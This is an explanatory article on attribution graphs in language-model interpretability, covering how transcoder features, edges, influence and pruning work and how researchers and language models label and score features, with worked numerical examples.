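# Labelling, patching and intervening on features in attribution graphs

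## What is an attribution graph, and what do its nodes and edges mean?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produces one output on one prompt. Its nodes run from the pieces of text in the prompt, through features, to the candidates for the next word. Features are learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The edges are arrows that show how much one node contributes to another. The method took its present form in March 2025, when *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

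Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work out the steps a trained model goes through from the numbers inside it.

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation, and the model continued with "DAG". Their attribution graph for this prompt, one of the first published, has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote a particular letter in a particular place of the acronym, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and then to the output. The meaning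 of the nodes and edges in such a graph depends on a series of substitutions that researchers make before drawing it.

### The parts of a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model then processes these embeddings through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

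Two kinds of component, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), read the vector at each position and add to it. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention pattern sets how much to draw from each earlier position, and a separate linear map sets what to copy from there. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. Normalisation rescales the vector before these components read it. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

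Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. An attribution graph essentially splits this sum into parts that a person can name. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used the same additive property to build the forerunner of today's method.

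### Features in place of neurons

Researchers came to regard neurons, the individual numbers in the middle of an MLP, as too mixed in meaning to be useful parts to name, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a widely used open-source library for drawing these graphs, adds that neurons are seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to determine when one is active.

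A transcoder is a way around both problems. It is a second network that researchers train to imitate an MLP, with many more units than the MLP has, of which only a few are active at a time. Its two steps are

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature activations, and f is a function that sets negative (or small) values to zero. Each feature owns two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature is active on a given input. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by the activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the true MLP output and the imitation, plus a penalty on feature activity. The two aims pull against each other, since a transcoder with fewer active features has less to build the output from.

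Transcoder features are much easier to interpret than neurons, though some remain unclear. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, alongside features from a rival method, without knowing which method each came from. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the 50, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. For a feature in GPT-2, another small model, they worked out which vocabulary tokens would activate it most directly. These included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests the feature represents Polish surnames.

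The alternative to the transcoder was the sparse autoencoder, an earlier, related method that reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. It therefore breaks up what the model represents at one point. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's computation. This makes simple edges possible, because a path between two features no longer has to pass through the nonlinear functions of thousands of neurons.

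Transcoders come in two designs. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is then a sum over all features at layer ℓ or below:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′.

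Ameisen and colleagues prefer CLTs because models often repeat the same step across several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their PLT graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each boosting the next. The CLT graph combined them all into features at layer 1. With 10 million features of either design, they report an average path length from prompt to output of 2.3 steps for CLTs and 3.7 for PLTs. However, CLTs use more memory, since they need roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as PLTs, where L is the number of layers in the model. The shorter graph also risks leaving out repeated steps that the original model does carry out.

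### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders yields a replacement model that roughly copies the original. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active per token, and it left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in about half of the test cases. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a copy that disagrees with the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Each layer's error distorts the input to the next, so the errors compound.

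The remedy is to build a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation at every token position. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoders, add the recorded differences back in as constants, and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. This makes every activation and logit exactly equal to the original model's on that prompt.

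This agreement comes from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the transcoders are good. Even a terrible transcoder would match with a large enough correction. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

Freezing also makes the arithmetic linear, except for the threshold that each feature's input must pass before the feature becomes active. With fixed patterns, attention only multiplies and adds, with fixed denominators, normalisation only rescales, and the MLPs have been removed. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph includes the information that attention carried from one token to another, but not why attention carried it there. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through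 the attention patterns, which their graph does not explain.

### Nodes and edges

The local replacement model contains four kinds of item, and each becomes a kind of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt, at its position | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP's output, at one position, that the transcoder missed | No | Yes |
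| Logit | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

A feature has one node for each position where it is active, so an inactive feature has none. Error nodes affect later features but have no incoming edges. The library of Hanna and colleagues creates logit nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if those are enough to make up 95% of the probability.

An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

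A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes per unit of source activation. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target's input. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so the node's own vector is used in place of the activation multiplied by the decoder vector.

The weight w has three factors, at least for per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, writes it as the decoder vector of the source, times a matrix J, times the encoder vector of the target. J is the frozen Jacobian, the linear map that carries the residual stream from the source's layer and position to the target's. If the two features are on the same token and no attention intervenes, J is the identity and w is the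 dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors, apart from rescaling by normalisation. If attention heads connect the two positions, J gains a term for each route through them, in proportion to the recorded attention. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its weight is a sum over those it writes to before the target reads.

These are all direct effects. If s acts on t through a third feature, that contribution is counted in the edge from the third feature to t.

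Edges are defined this way so that they add up. A feature's preactivation, its input before the threshold, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is the sum of everything that earlier nodes wrote, directly or through frozen attention, so the dot product splits into one term for each source, and each term is an edge. Apart from constant bias terms, the preactivation of t is therefore the sum of A(s→t) over all sources s. If the source above contributes 2, an embedding 1.5 and another feature −0.5, the preactivation is 3. With a threshold of 1, the feature is active with a value of 3. If the contributions summed to 0.8, the feature would stay at zero and would not appear in the graph.

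The edges are quick to compute. One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all edges into it, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether the open Qwen-3 models plan ahead, reports times from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. It computed incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

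### Influence

A feature in an early layer may have only a weak edge to the output but still affect it strongly through a chain of later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute each node's influence, which adds up its effects over all paths. They first drop the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Each edge is then a share of the target node's input, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

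Suppose a logit gets 60% of its input from feature Q and 40% from feature P. Q gets 75% of its input from P and 25% from an error node. P and the error node are starting points, meaning they have no inputs. P reaches the logit directly with a strength of 0.40 and through Q with a strength of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, so its influence is 0.85. The error node reaches the logit only through Q, so its influence is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Q has an influence of 0.60. The three influences add up to more than 1 because everything that reaches the logit through Q is counted both for Q and for the starting point it came from. The influences of the two starting points alone add up to 1.

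For a graph with thousands of nodes a matrix does the same bookkeeping. Let A hold the rescaled edges, with one row per target and one column per source. Then A² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on, and the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because the graph has no loops. In the small example, P's 0.40 comes from A and its 0.45 from A², and all higher powers are zero. When a graph has several logits, a node's score is the average of its influences on them, weighted by their probabilities.

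Dropping the signs hides whether inputs reinforce or cancel each other. A feature with inputs of +10 and −9 has a net input of 1, yet the rescaled shares are 53% and 47%, the same as if both inputs had been positive. A node with high influence is heavily involved in the output, but only the signed edges show whether it pushed the output up or down. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead defines influence with its sign and takes absolute values only when it ranks features.

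### Pruning and the two scores

A full graph is too large to read, since about a hundred features are active per token and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune it, starting with the nodes. They rank the nodes by influence on the logits and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's own influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph a manageable size, and they call the thresholds arbitrary.

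Two scores measure how much of the computation runs through nodes that a person could in principle interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them most clearly. Completeness is the fraction of each node's inputs that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output. Replacement is the fraction of paths from prompt to logit that run through features all the way.

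The two scores differ in the small example. If P is a token of the prompt, the replacement score is 0.85, because the remaining 0.15 comes from paths that begin at an error node. The completeness score is higher, at about 0.91. Errors make up none of the logit's direct input and 25% of Q's, so with weights of 1 and 0.60 the score is (1 + 0.60 × 0.75) / 1.60. Completeness gives partial credit for a node that is mostly accounted for, whereas replacement excludes any path that contains an error.

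Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores, so the scores also show what pruning costs. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four settings:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default leaves 55 nodes, few enough for a patient person to go through, but it drops almost a third of the weighted inputs. Pruned graphs for longer prompts are larger, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

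The choice of transcoder mainly affects the replacement score. For dictionaries of 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with PLTs. A similar error rate at each node lowers the replacement score more when paths are longer, as they are with PLTs. Open tools have since reached higher scores on small models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

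These scores are hard to compare across papers. The probe-prompting paper notes that on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, the scores for a subgraph count only the features a user has grouped. Scores can also vary with length. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, whose features cover whole turns of a conversation, both scores rose as the conversations grew from two turns to six, and the paper only guesses at why.

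Imitating the original model's outputs more closely also doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a 2025 review in which several laboratories describe their attempts to reproduce and extend the method. One experiment in the review further trained a variant of PLTs for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

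### A hypothesis about the original model

Even with a replacement score of 1, the main uncertainty would still be whether the local replacement model reaches its output by the same steps as the original model. The edges are exact for the replacement model, and its logits match the original's on the prompt, but two models can produce the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which the steps agree mechanistic faithfulness, and they had to measure it separately by perturbing both models and comparing the results.

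Graphs are also narrow in scope. The 2025 review describes them as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. It also reports that error nodes are often so prevalent that they block the important paths.

For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, usually about a short part of it, such as one feature activating another and so making a certain token more likely. For example, if the path from "Digital" in the acronym graph is real, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the later features that promote a D and make "DAG" less likely. Researchers can test this only by changing those features in the original model and running it again.

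## How does a researcher read a feature and give it a label?

Training gives a feature an index number but no name. In the acronym graph from the 18-layer model, for example, one of the nodes that contribute to "DAG" is feature 5477227. Before testing a path through that node, a researcher has to work out what the feature responds to or does and write a label of a few words.

### What the interface shows for one node

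Most of the evidence for a label comes from ordinary text. Researchers run many documents through the model, record how active each feature is on every token, and sort the results into bands from the strongest activation down to zero. Hanna and colleagues describe a display that shows a random sample of snippets from each band and highlights the tokens where the feature is most active. The top band is usually the most informative. The weaker bands show whether the pattern holds at lower activations, and often it doesn't, because small activations tend to mix unrelated meanings.

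Two lists next to the snippets show the tokens the feature most promotes and the tokens it most suppresses. They come from multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last residual stream vector into logits. The lists reflect only the feature's direct effect on the output. Features in early layers act mainly through later features, so their lists are often uninformative.

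Finally, the display lists the feature's strongest incoming and outgoing edges. Unlike the snippets and token lists, these edges depend on the prompt.

Anthropic's interface places each feature node at the token position where it is active and draws error nodes as diamonds. Hovering over a node shows its display, clicking selects it, and other keys pin or group nodes. Hanna and colleagues built the same interface into their library, with four panes: the whole graph, the edges of the selected node, its snippets and token lists, and a smaller graph of the pinned nodes. The page's web address stores the pinned nodes and labels, so users can share a finished graph as a link.

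Neuronpedia lets users generate and read attribution graphs without writing code. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes how a user types a prompt and gets a graph for the open model Gemma-2-2B a few seconds later. Hovering over a node shows a ready-made description. For the later layers, the default description is one written by a language model.

### Input features, output features and the ones in between

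Input features, which are active on particular tokens or closely related ones, are the easiest to label. They are common in early layers. One feature in the 18-layer model is strongly active on "digital" and similar words such as "digitize", but not on other words, so Ameisen and colleagues label it "digital". Another, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, is active on numbers that end in 6, and also on "six" and "June".

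Output features promote a particular next token or category of tokens, and they are common in late layers. Their labels take the form "say X". A researcher can usually recognize an output feature by the tokens that come right after it is active, which have more in common than the tokens where it is active. The "say dag" feature in the acronym graph promotes "dag" more than any other token. It is active just before "dag" in "Aquadag" (a coating), "Mesdag" (a Dutch museum) and "Riksdag" (the Swedish parliament), none of which is written in capitals as acronyms usually are.

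Other output features are harder to recognise. One that promotes sports has "lac" among its tokens, which makes sense only as the start of "lacrosse". In its snippets, the next word often isn't a sport, although a sport would usually fit.

A reader who looks only at the highlighted tokens will miss many output features. Lin describes a Gemma feature that an earlier labelling method, which relied mostly on those tokens, labelled "citation numbers". The next token was "8" in every snippet, so the better label was "say 8". The feature's promoted tokens would not have helped, because they had nothing to do with 8. Another feature could be labelled from its promoted tokens, which were all cities, although its snippets had suggested a mixture of places, political words and code.

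Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them usually takes several kinds of evidence. Some represent a property of the context, such as the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals. Others perform a function, such as "add 9", which makes the model output a number nine greater than one in the text. Ameisen and colleagues label one feature "say _D", with the underscore standing for any letter, because it is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D and many of the tokens it promotes also have D as their second letter. They tentatively label another feature as suppressing acronyms, because it is active on the first letter of uppercase strings that don't seem to be acronyms and the tokens it most suppresses look like parts of acronyms.

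### One feature from display to label

Feature 5477227 is in layer 15 of the 18-layer model. The snippets that activate it most strongly are mostly from technical and legal documents and contain acronyms such as "SEDA" (Standby Equity Distribution Agreement), "ERDA" (Energy Research and Development Administration) and "JPDA" (joint probabilistic data association). In all three, DA follows the first two letters. The feature could still be an input feature that detects DA, or one that detects acronyms in general.

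The tokens that the feature promotes help narrow down its label. The top ones are "ada", "da", "adas", "oda", "eda" and "dam", which all contain "da". On the acronym prompt, the feature is active on the final "N", before any D or A appears in the acronym, so it seems to promote these letters rather than respond to them.

In the weakest band, the snippets include the names "Rangda" and "Luda" and "TUISDAY", a misprint of "Tuesday". These snippets still contain the letters, but few contain acronyms. A label that mentioned acronyms would therefore fit the strong activations better than the weak ones.

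The edges fit this reading. The two strongest inputs come from a "digital" feature (+0.098) and an "analyses" feature (+0.083) on earlier tokens, and another comes from a "say D_" feature (+0.054). The strongest output (+0.118) goes to a layer 17 feature that mostly promotes "DA_", and weaker outputs go to "say dag" and to the "dag" logit. Ameisen and colleagues label the feature "say _DA_". The third-strongest input (+0.071) is an error node, so part of what activates the feature remains unexplained.

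Researchers need some caution when using edges as evidence for a label. If a researcher labels a feature "say D" because it receives input from "Digital", the label isn't independent evidence for a path from "Digital" to "say D". Snippets and token lists don't have this problem, since they don't depend on the graph.

### Addition, where labels can be checked

For most features, nobody can list every input that matters, so a label is a guess based on samples. Two-digit addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation on the "=" token. An operand plot shows the results for one feature on a 100 × 100 grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. For these prompts, the plot completely describes when the feature is active.

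The shapes on the grid correspond to different roles:

| Shape | Condition for the feature to be active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | One of the numbers meets a condition | "add _9": a number to be added ends in 9 |
| Separate points, often repeated in a grid | Each number meets its own condition | "_6 + _9": one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Diagonal lines | The sum meets a condition | "sum = _5": the sum ends in 5 |

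Some features are less exact. For example, a feature for numbers near 36 and 60 produces a smeared patch instead of a point. Two other plots show how strongly a feature promotes each number as the answer and how strongly each number token feeds into the feature.

Using operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on text snippets alone. For example, they had labelled a "_6 + _9" feature "sum = _5". Whenever the feature is active in a sum, the answer ends in 5, and the feature directly promotes answers that end in 5, so both the snippets and the token list support the wrong label. The two labels differ only on sums such as 7 + 8, where a true "sum = _5" feature is active and a "_6 + _9" feature isn't. On the grid, 1,000 of the 10,000 problems have a sum ending in 5, but only 100 have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9.

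The mistake changes the explanation of how the model adds. In the graph for 36 + 59, "_6 + _9" feeds into "sum = _5". If the first feature were mislabelled, the graph would show one "sum ends in 5" feature activating another and omit the step in which the model combines the two last digits.

That step has to exist, for a mathematical reason. A feature's preactivation is a sum of its inputs, so if it reads the two numbers directly, it is one term for a plus another for b plus a constant. It follows that

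pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = pre(1, 3) + pre(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same four terms. A feature for "sum = 5" must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both preactivations on the left exceed its threshold. At least one on the right must then exceed it too, and the feature is wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore compute a general sum from the two numbers in one step. Features such as "_6 + _9" supply the intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup table features.

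They also had trouble distinguishing features for approximate size at different scales. In other cases they couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the text samples. They expect labelling to be much harder for subjects such as refusal, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features. Those subjects have no equivalent of the operand plot, so such mistakes could go unnoticed.

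### Strong weights between features that never act together

The strongest weights connecting a feature to other features seem like natural evidence for its label. A virtual weight connects two features on the same token without involving attention. It is the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and the other's encoder vector, so it is the same on every prompt.

Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. As a result, unrelated features have nonzero dot products, some of them large. These accidental connections are called interference weights.

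They can also affect a feature's token list. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that clearly means "say 15" but also strongly promotes "gag", "duty" and "temper". They believe this does the model almost no harm, because "duty" is hardly ever a plausible next word when the feature is active. If its probability is one in ten million, raising its logit by 3 multiplies that by about 20, to only about two in a million.

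A "say a game name" feature in layer 13 shows the same problem between features. Ranked by virtual weight, its strongest connections include features for calendar dates, car design, peptides and oil refinement. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

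TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here V is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, and E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight for tokens where the target is strongly active. A pair with a virtual weight of 2 scores 0 if the two features are never active together. A pair with a virtual weight of 0.5 scores 1.5 if the source has an activation of 3 whenever the target is active. With this ranking, the features most strongly connected to the game feature include those for Texas Hold'em, billiards, sudoku, blackjack and board games.

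The TWERA correction has faults. It gives some extremely small virtual weights high scores just because the two features are often active together, so it reorders the connections far more than removing interference would require. The new list for the game feature includes features for "of", "in" and the comma, perhaps because they are active in almost any text. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero even though it is real.

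Ameisen and colleagues had inferred interference from the fact that many large weights connect features that are never active together, which they describe as suggestive. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured it directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder for its MLP, then wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, and helpfulness is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) would rise. For a weight w into a token's logit,

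effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives that token. However large w is, the score stays close to zero if p is always close to zero.

The strongest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", as if to complete a word. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only make predictions worse. It has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness rather than strength puts "T" and "E" at the top, which are common continuations in capitalised text.

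Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. The strongest weights of a Chinese-text feature in the same model point to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights point to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, but some harmful weights stay near the top.

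A feature for line breaks in computer code was even more confusing. Turner and colleagues found that the position inputs it receives directly nearly cancel those it receives through attention. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, so reading those weights alone would suggest that it tracks position. The weights with the most effect are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings in the information that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature from also being strongly active on spaces.

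Removing the least effective 70% of weights across the whole model raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. However, nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so filtering still leaves tens of millions to interpret. Helpfulness also takes too much computation to measure in large models. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gives similar results to a version of the co-activation scores, and suggest that measures requiring less computation, such as TWERA, may remain useful for large models.

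Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem, because an edge between two features appears only when both are active on the prompt. The lists of promoted tokens aren't filtered this way, so an odd token on a list is weak evidence against a label, especially if it would never be a plausible next word where the feature is active.

### Labels that hold on the prompt but not in general

Some features have several unrelated meanings, especially in early layers. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model's graph has a feature that responds to both Michael Jordan and the old west, and another that responds to Jordan and to democracy in Chinese text. A third is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues group such features under "Michael Jordan and celebrities" if they share the meaning relevant to the prompt. This grouping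 is reasonable for explaining why the model answers "basketball", but the label would be a poor guide to what the features do on other prompts.

A label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. In their smallest transcoder, which had 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, which had 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Each of these features may represent a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next, and the label "say during" omits that context.

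The opposite problem occurs when a general feature doesn't activate on some of the cases it would be expected to cover, because more specific features activate on those cases instead. For example, a feature might activate on US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. The label "US cities" would seem right in most snippets, but the feature wouldn't activate on the two best-known cities.

Ameisen and colleagues regard the gap between labels and actual activations as a major source of error, but find that even imperfect labels reveal a good deal of structure in a graph. The gap matters most when researchers compare prompts. Two graphs may both contain a node labelled "say during" yet share no "during" features, so researchers can't assume that a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on the other.

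## Can a language model write the labels, and how are labels scored?

Reading features by hand is too slow to cover a whole transcoder. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three specialists judged ready-made labels, averaging about 50 seconds per judgement. At that speed, one person would need more than 15 years without a break to check a transcoder with 10 million features. Researchers therefore have language models write most labels and usually score them too.

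### From sample text to a score

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace the standard procedure to Bills and colleagues, who proposed it for neurons in 2023. Others later applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. It has three steps:

1. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect passages where the feature is active.
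2. They show some of these passages to a language model, called the explainer, and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. The description becomes the label.
3. They give the label and some new passages to another model, called the scorer, and measure how well it predicts where the feature is active.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used 10 million tokens of text. To label each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted. Four passages came from each of ten bands of activation strength, so that the label would cover weak activations as well as strong ones. The same model then scored the label on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it wasn't.

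In the small model Pythia-160M, labels for transcoder features picked out the right passages 78.7% of the time, compared with 70.2% for sparse autoencoder features. This is encouraging for attribution graphs, which use transcoders, but most tests of automated labels have used sparse autoencoders, so their results are only a rough guide to how accurate the labels in a graph are.

### What each score measures

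| Score | Task | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token from the label | The size of the activations, and any effect on the output |
| Detection | Decide from the label whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | Which token activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens fit the label | Whether the label would locate those tokens without the highlighting |
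| Intruder detection | Find the one passage in five where the feature is inactive, without a label | Whether any particular label is right |
| Generation | Write new text and check whether it activates the feature | Activations on kinds of text that the new passages don't cover |
| Output scoring | Change the feature's activation and check whether the label fits the tokens that become more likely | What activates the feature |

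Simulation is the oldest and most detailed of these. Its score is the correlation between the true activations a_t and the predictions p_t over all tokens t:

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (p_t − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are averages. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0, a prediction of 0, 0, 8, 0 gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 0, 0, 8, with the peak one token late, gets −0.33. Simulation also takes a lot of computation. Paulo and colleagues ran it on only 50 features, compared with 500 for detection and fuzzing.

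Intruder detection measures the quality of a feature without relying on its label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew four passages from the same band of activation strength, added an intruder passage where the feature was inactive, and highlighted tokens in all five. They tried to pick out the intruder themselves for 56 features of a small model and succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. A feature that fails this test probably has no clear pattern for any explainer to describe.

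### How a precise label can miss most activations

Suppose a feature is active on passages about any parliament, but its label is "the Swedish parliament". In a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, the scorer answers "yes" to 10 of the active ones and 1 of the inactive ones. Its precision is high, since 10 of its 11 "yes" answers are right (91%). But its recall is only 20%, because it found 10 of the 50 active passages. Balanced accuracy, a common way to report detection, averages the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected:

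(10/50 + 49/50) / 2 = 0.59

Guessing would give 0.50, so the score shows that the label is bad. But if the researcher had tested only the passages with the strongest activations, and all 50 happened to be about Sweden, the scorer would have accepted every active passage and the same label would have scored 0.99.

The test also scores overly broad labels too highly. Few randomly chosen passages are about politics, so the label "politics" fits all 50 active passages and perhaps 3 of the 50 inactive ones, which would give it a score of 0.97.

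*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) uses a stricter test. A language model reads the label and writes one set of texts that fit it and another that narrowly miss it. The feature should be active on the first set and inactive on the second, and a label passes only if both success rates reach 80%. The label "politics" is too broad for the parliament feature, which would often be inactive on text written to fit it. "The Swedish parliament" is too narrow, because a near miss might be about the Norwegian parliament, and the feature would be active on that text.

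### Describing what a feature promotes

An explainer that is given only activating text misses many "say X" features, as does a reader who looks only at the highlighted tokens. For example, Neuronpedia's older method labelled a "say 8" feature "citation numbers".

The newer method, which Lin released in June 2025, also gives the explainer a list of the tokens that come right after the strongest activations and a list of the tokens the feature most promotes. If the next tokens follow a pattern, the explainer must answer with "say" followed by the pattern. Lin also instructs the explainer to be brief, which cut one 23-word description to "sounds". Lin applied the method to layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B, late in the model, where output features are common. Lin warned that an explainer working from lists of tokens may miss subtle patterns spread over longer passages, but had not yet found an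 example.

To include a feature's indirect effects on the output, which the list of promoted tokens leaves out, researchers can amplify the feature in the running model and record which logits rise and which fall. Liu and colleagues score an output label on these changes:

output score = (rise covered by the label − fall wrongly covered by the label) / total rise

For example, suppose the logits rise by 10 in total. A label that fits tokens accounting for 7 of that rise, and also fits a token whose logit fell by 1, scores (7 − 1) / 10 = 0.6, which is above the pass mark of 0.5.

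They then compared the input and output labels of 215 features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, all of which had passed on both labels. In 70.7% of them, the feature responded to one thing and promoted another, though the two were usually related. One feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". In about 7% of features, Liu and colleagues could not find a connection. One of these is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A language model helped to classify the pairs, and the boundary between related and identical meanings is partly a matter of judgement, so the exact share of features whose labels differ is uncertain.

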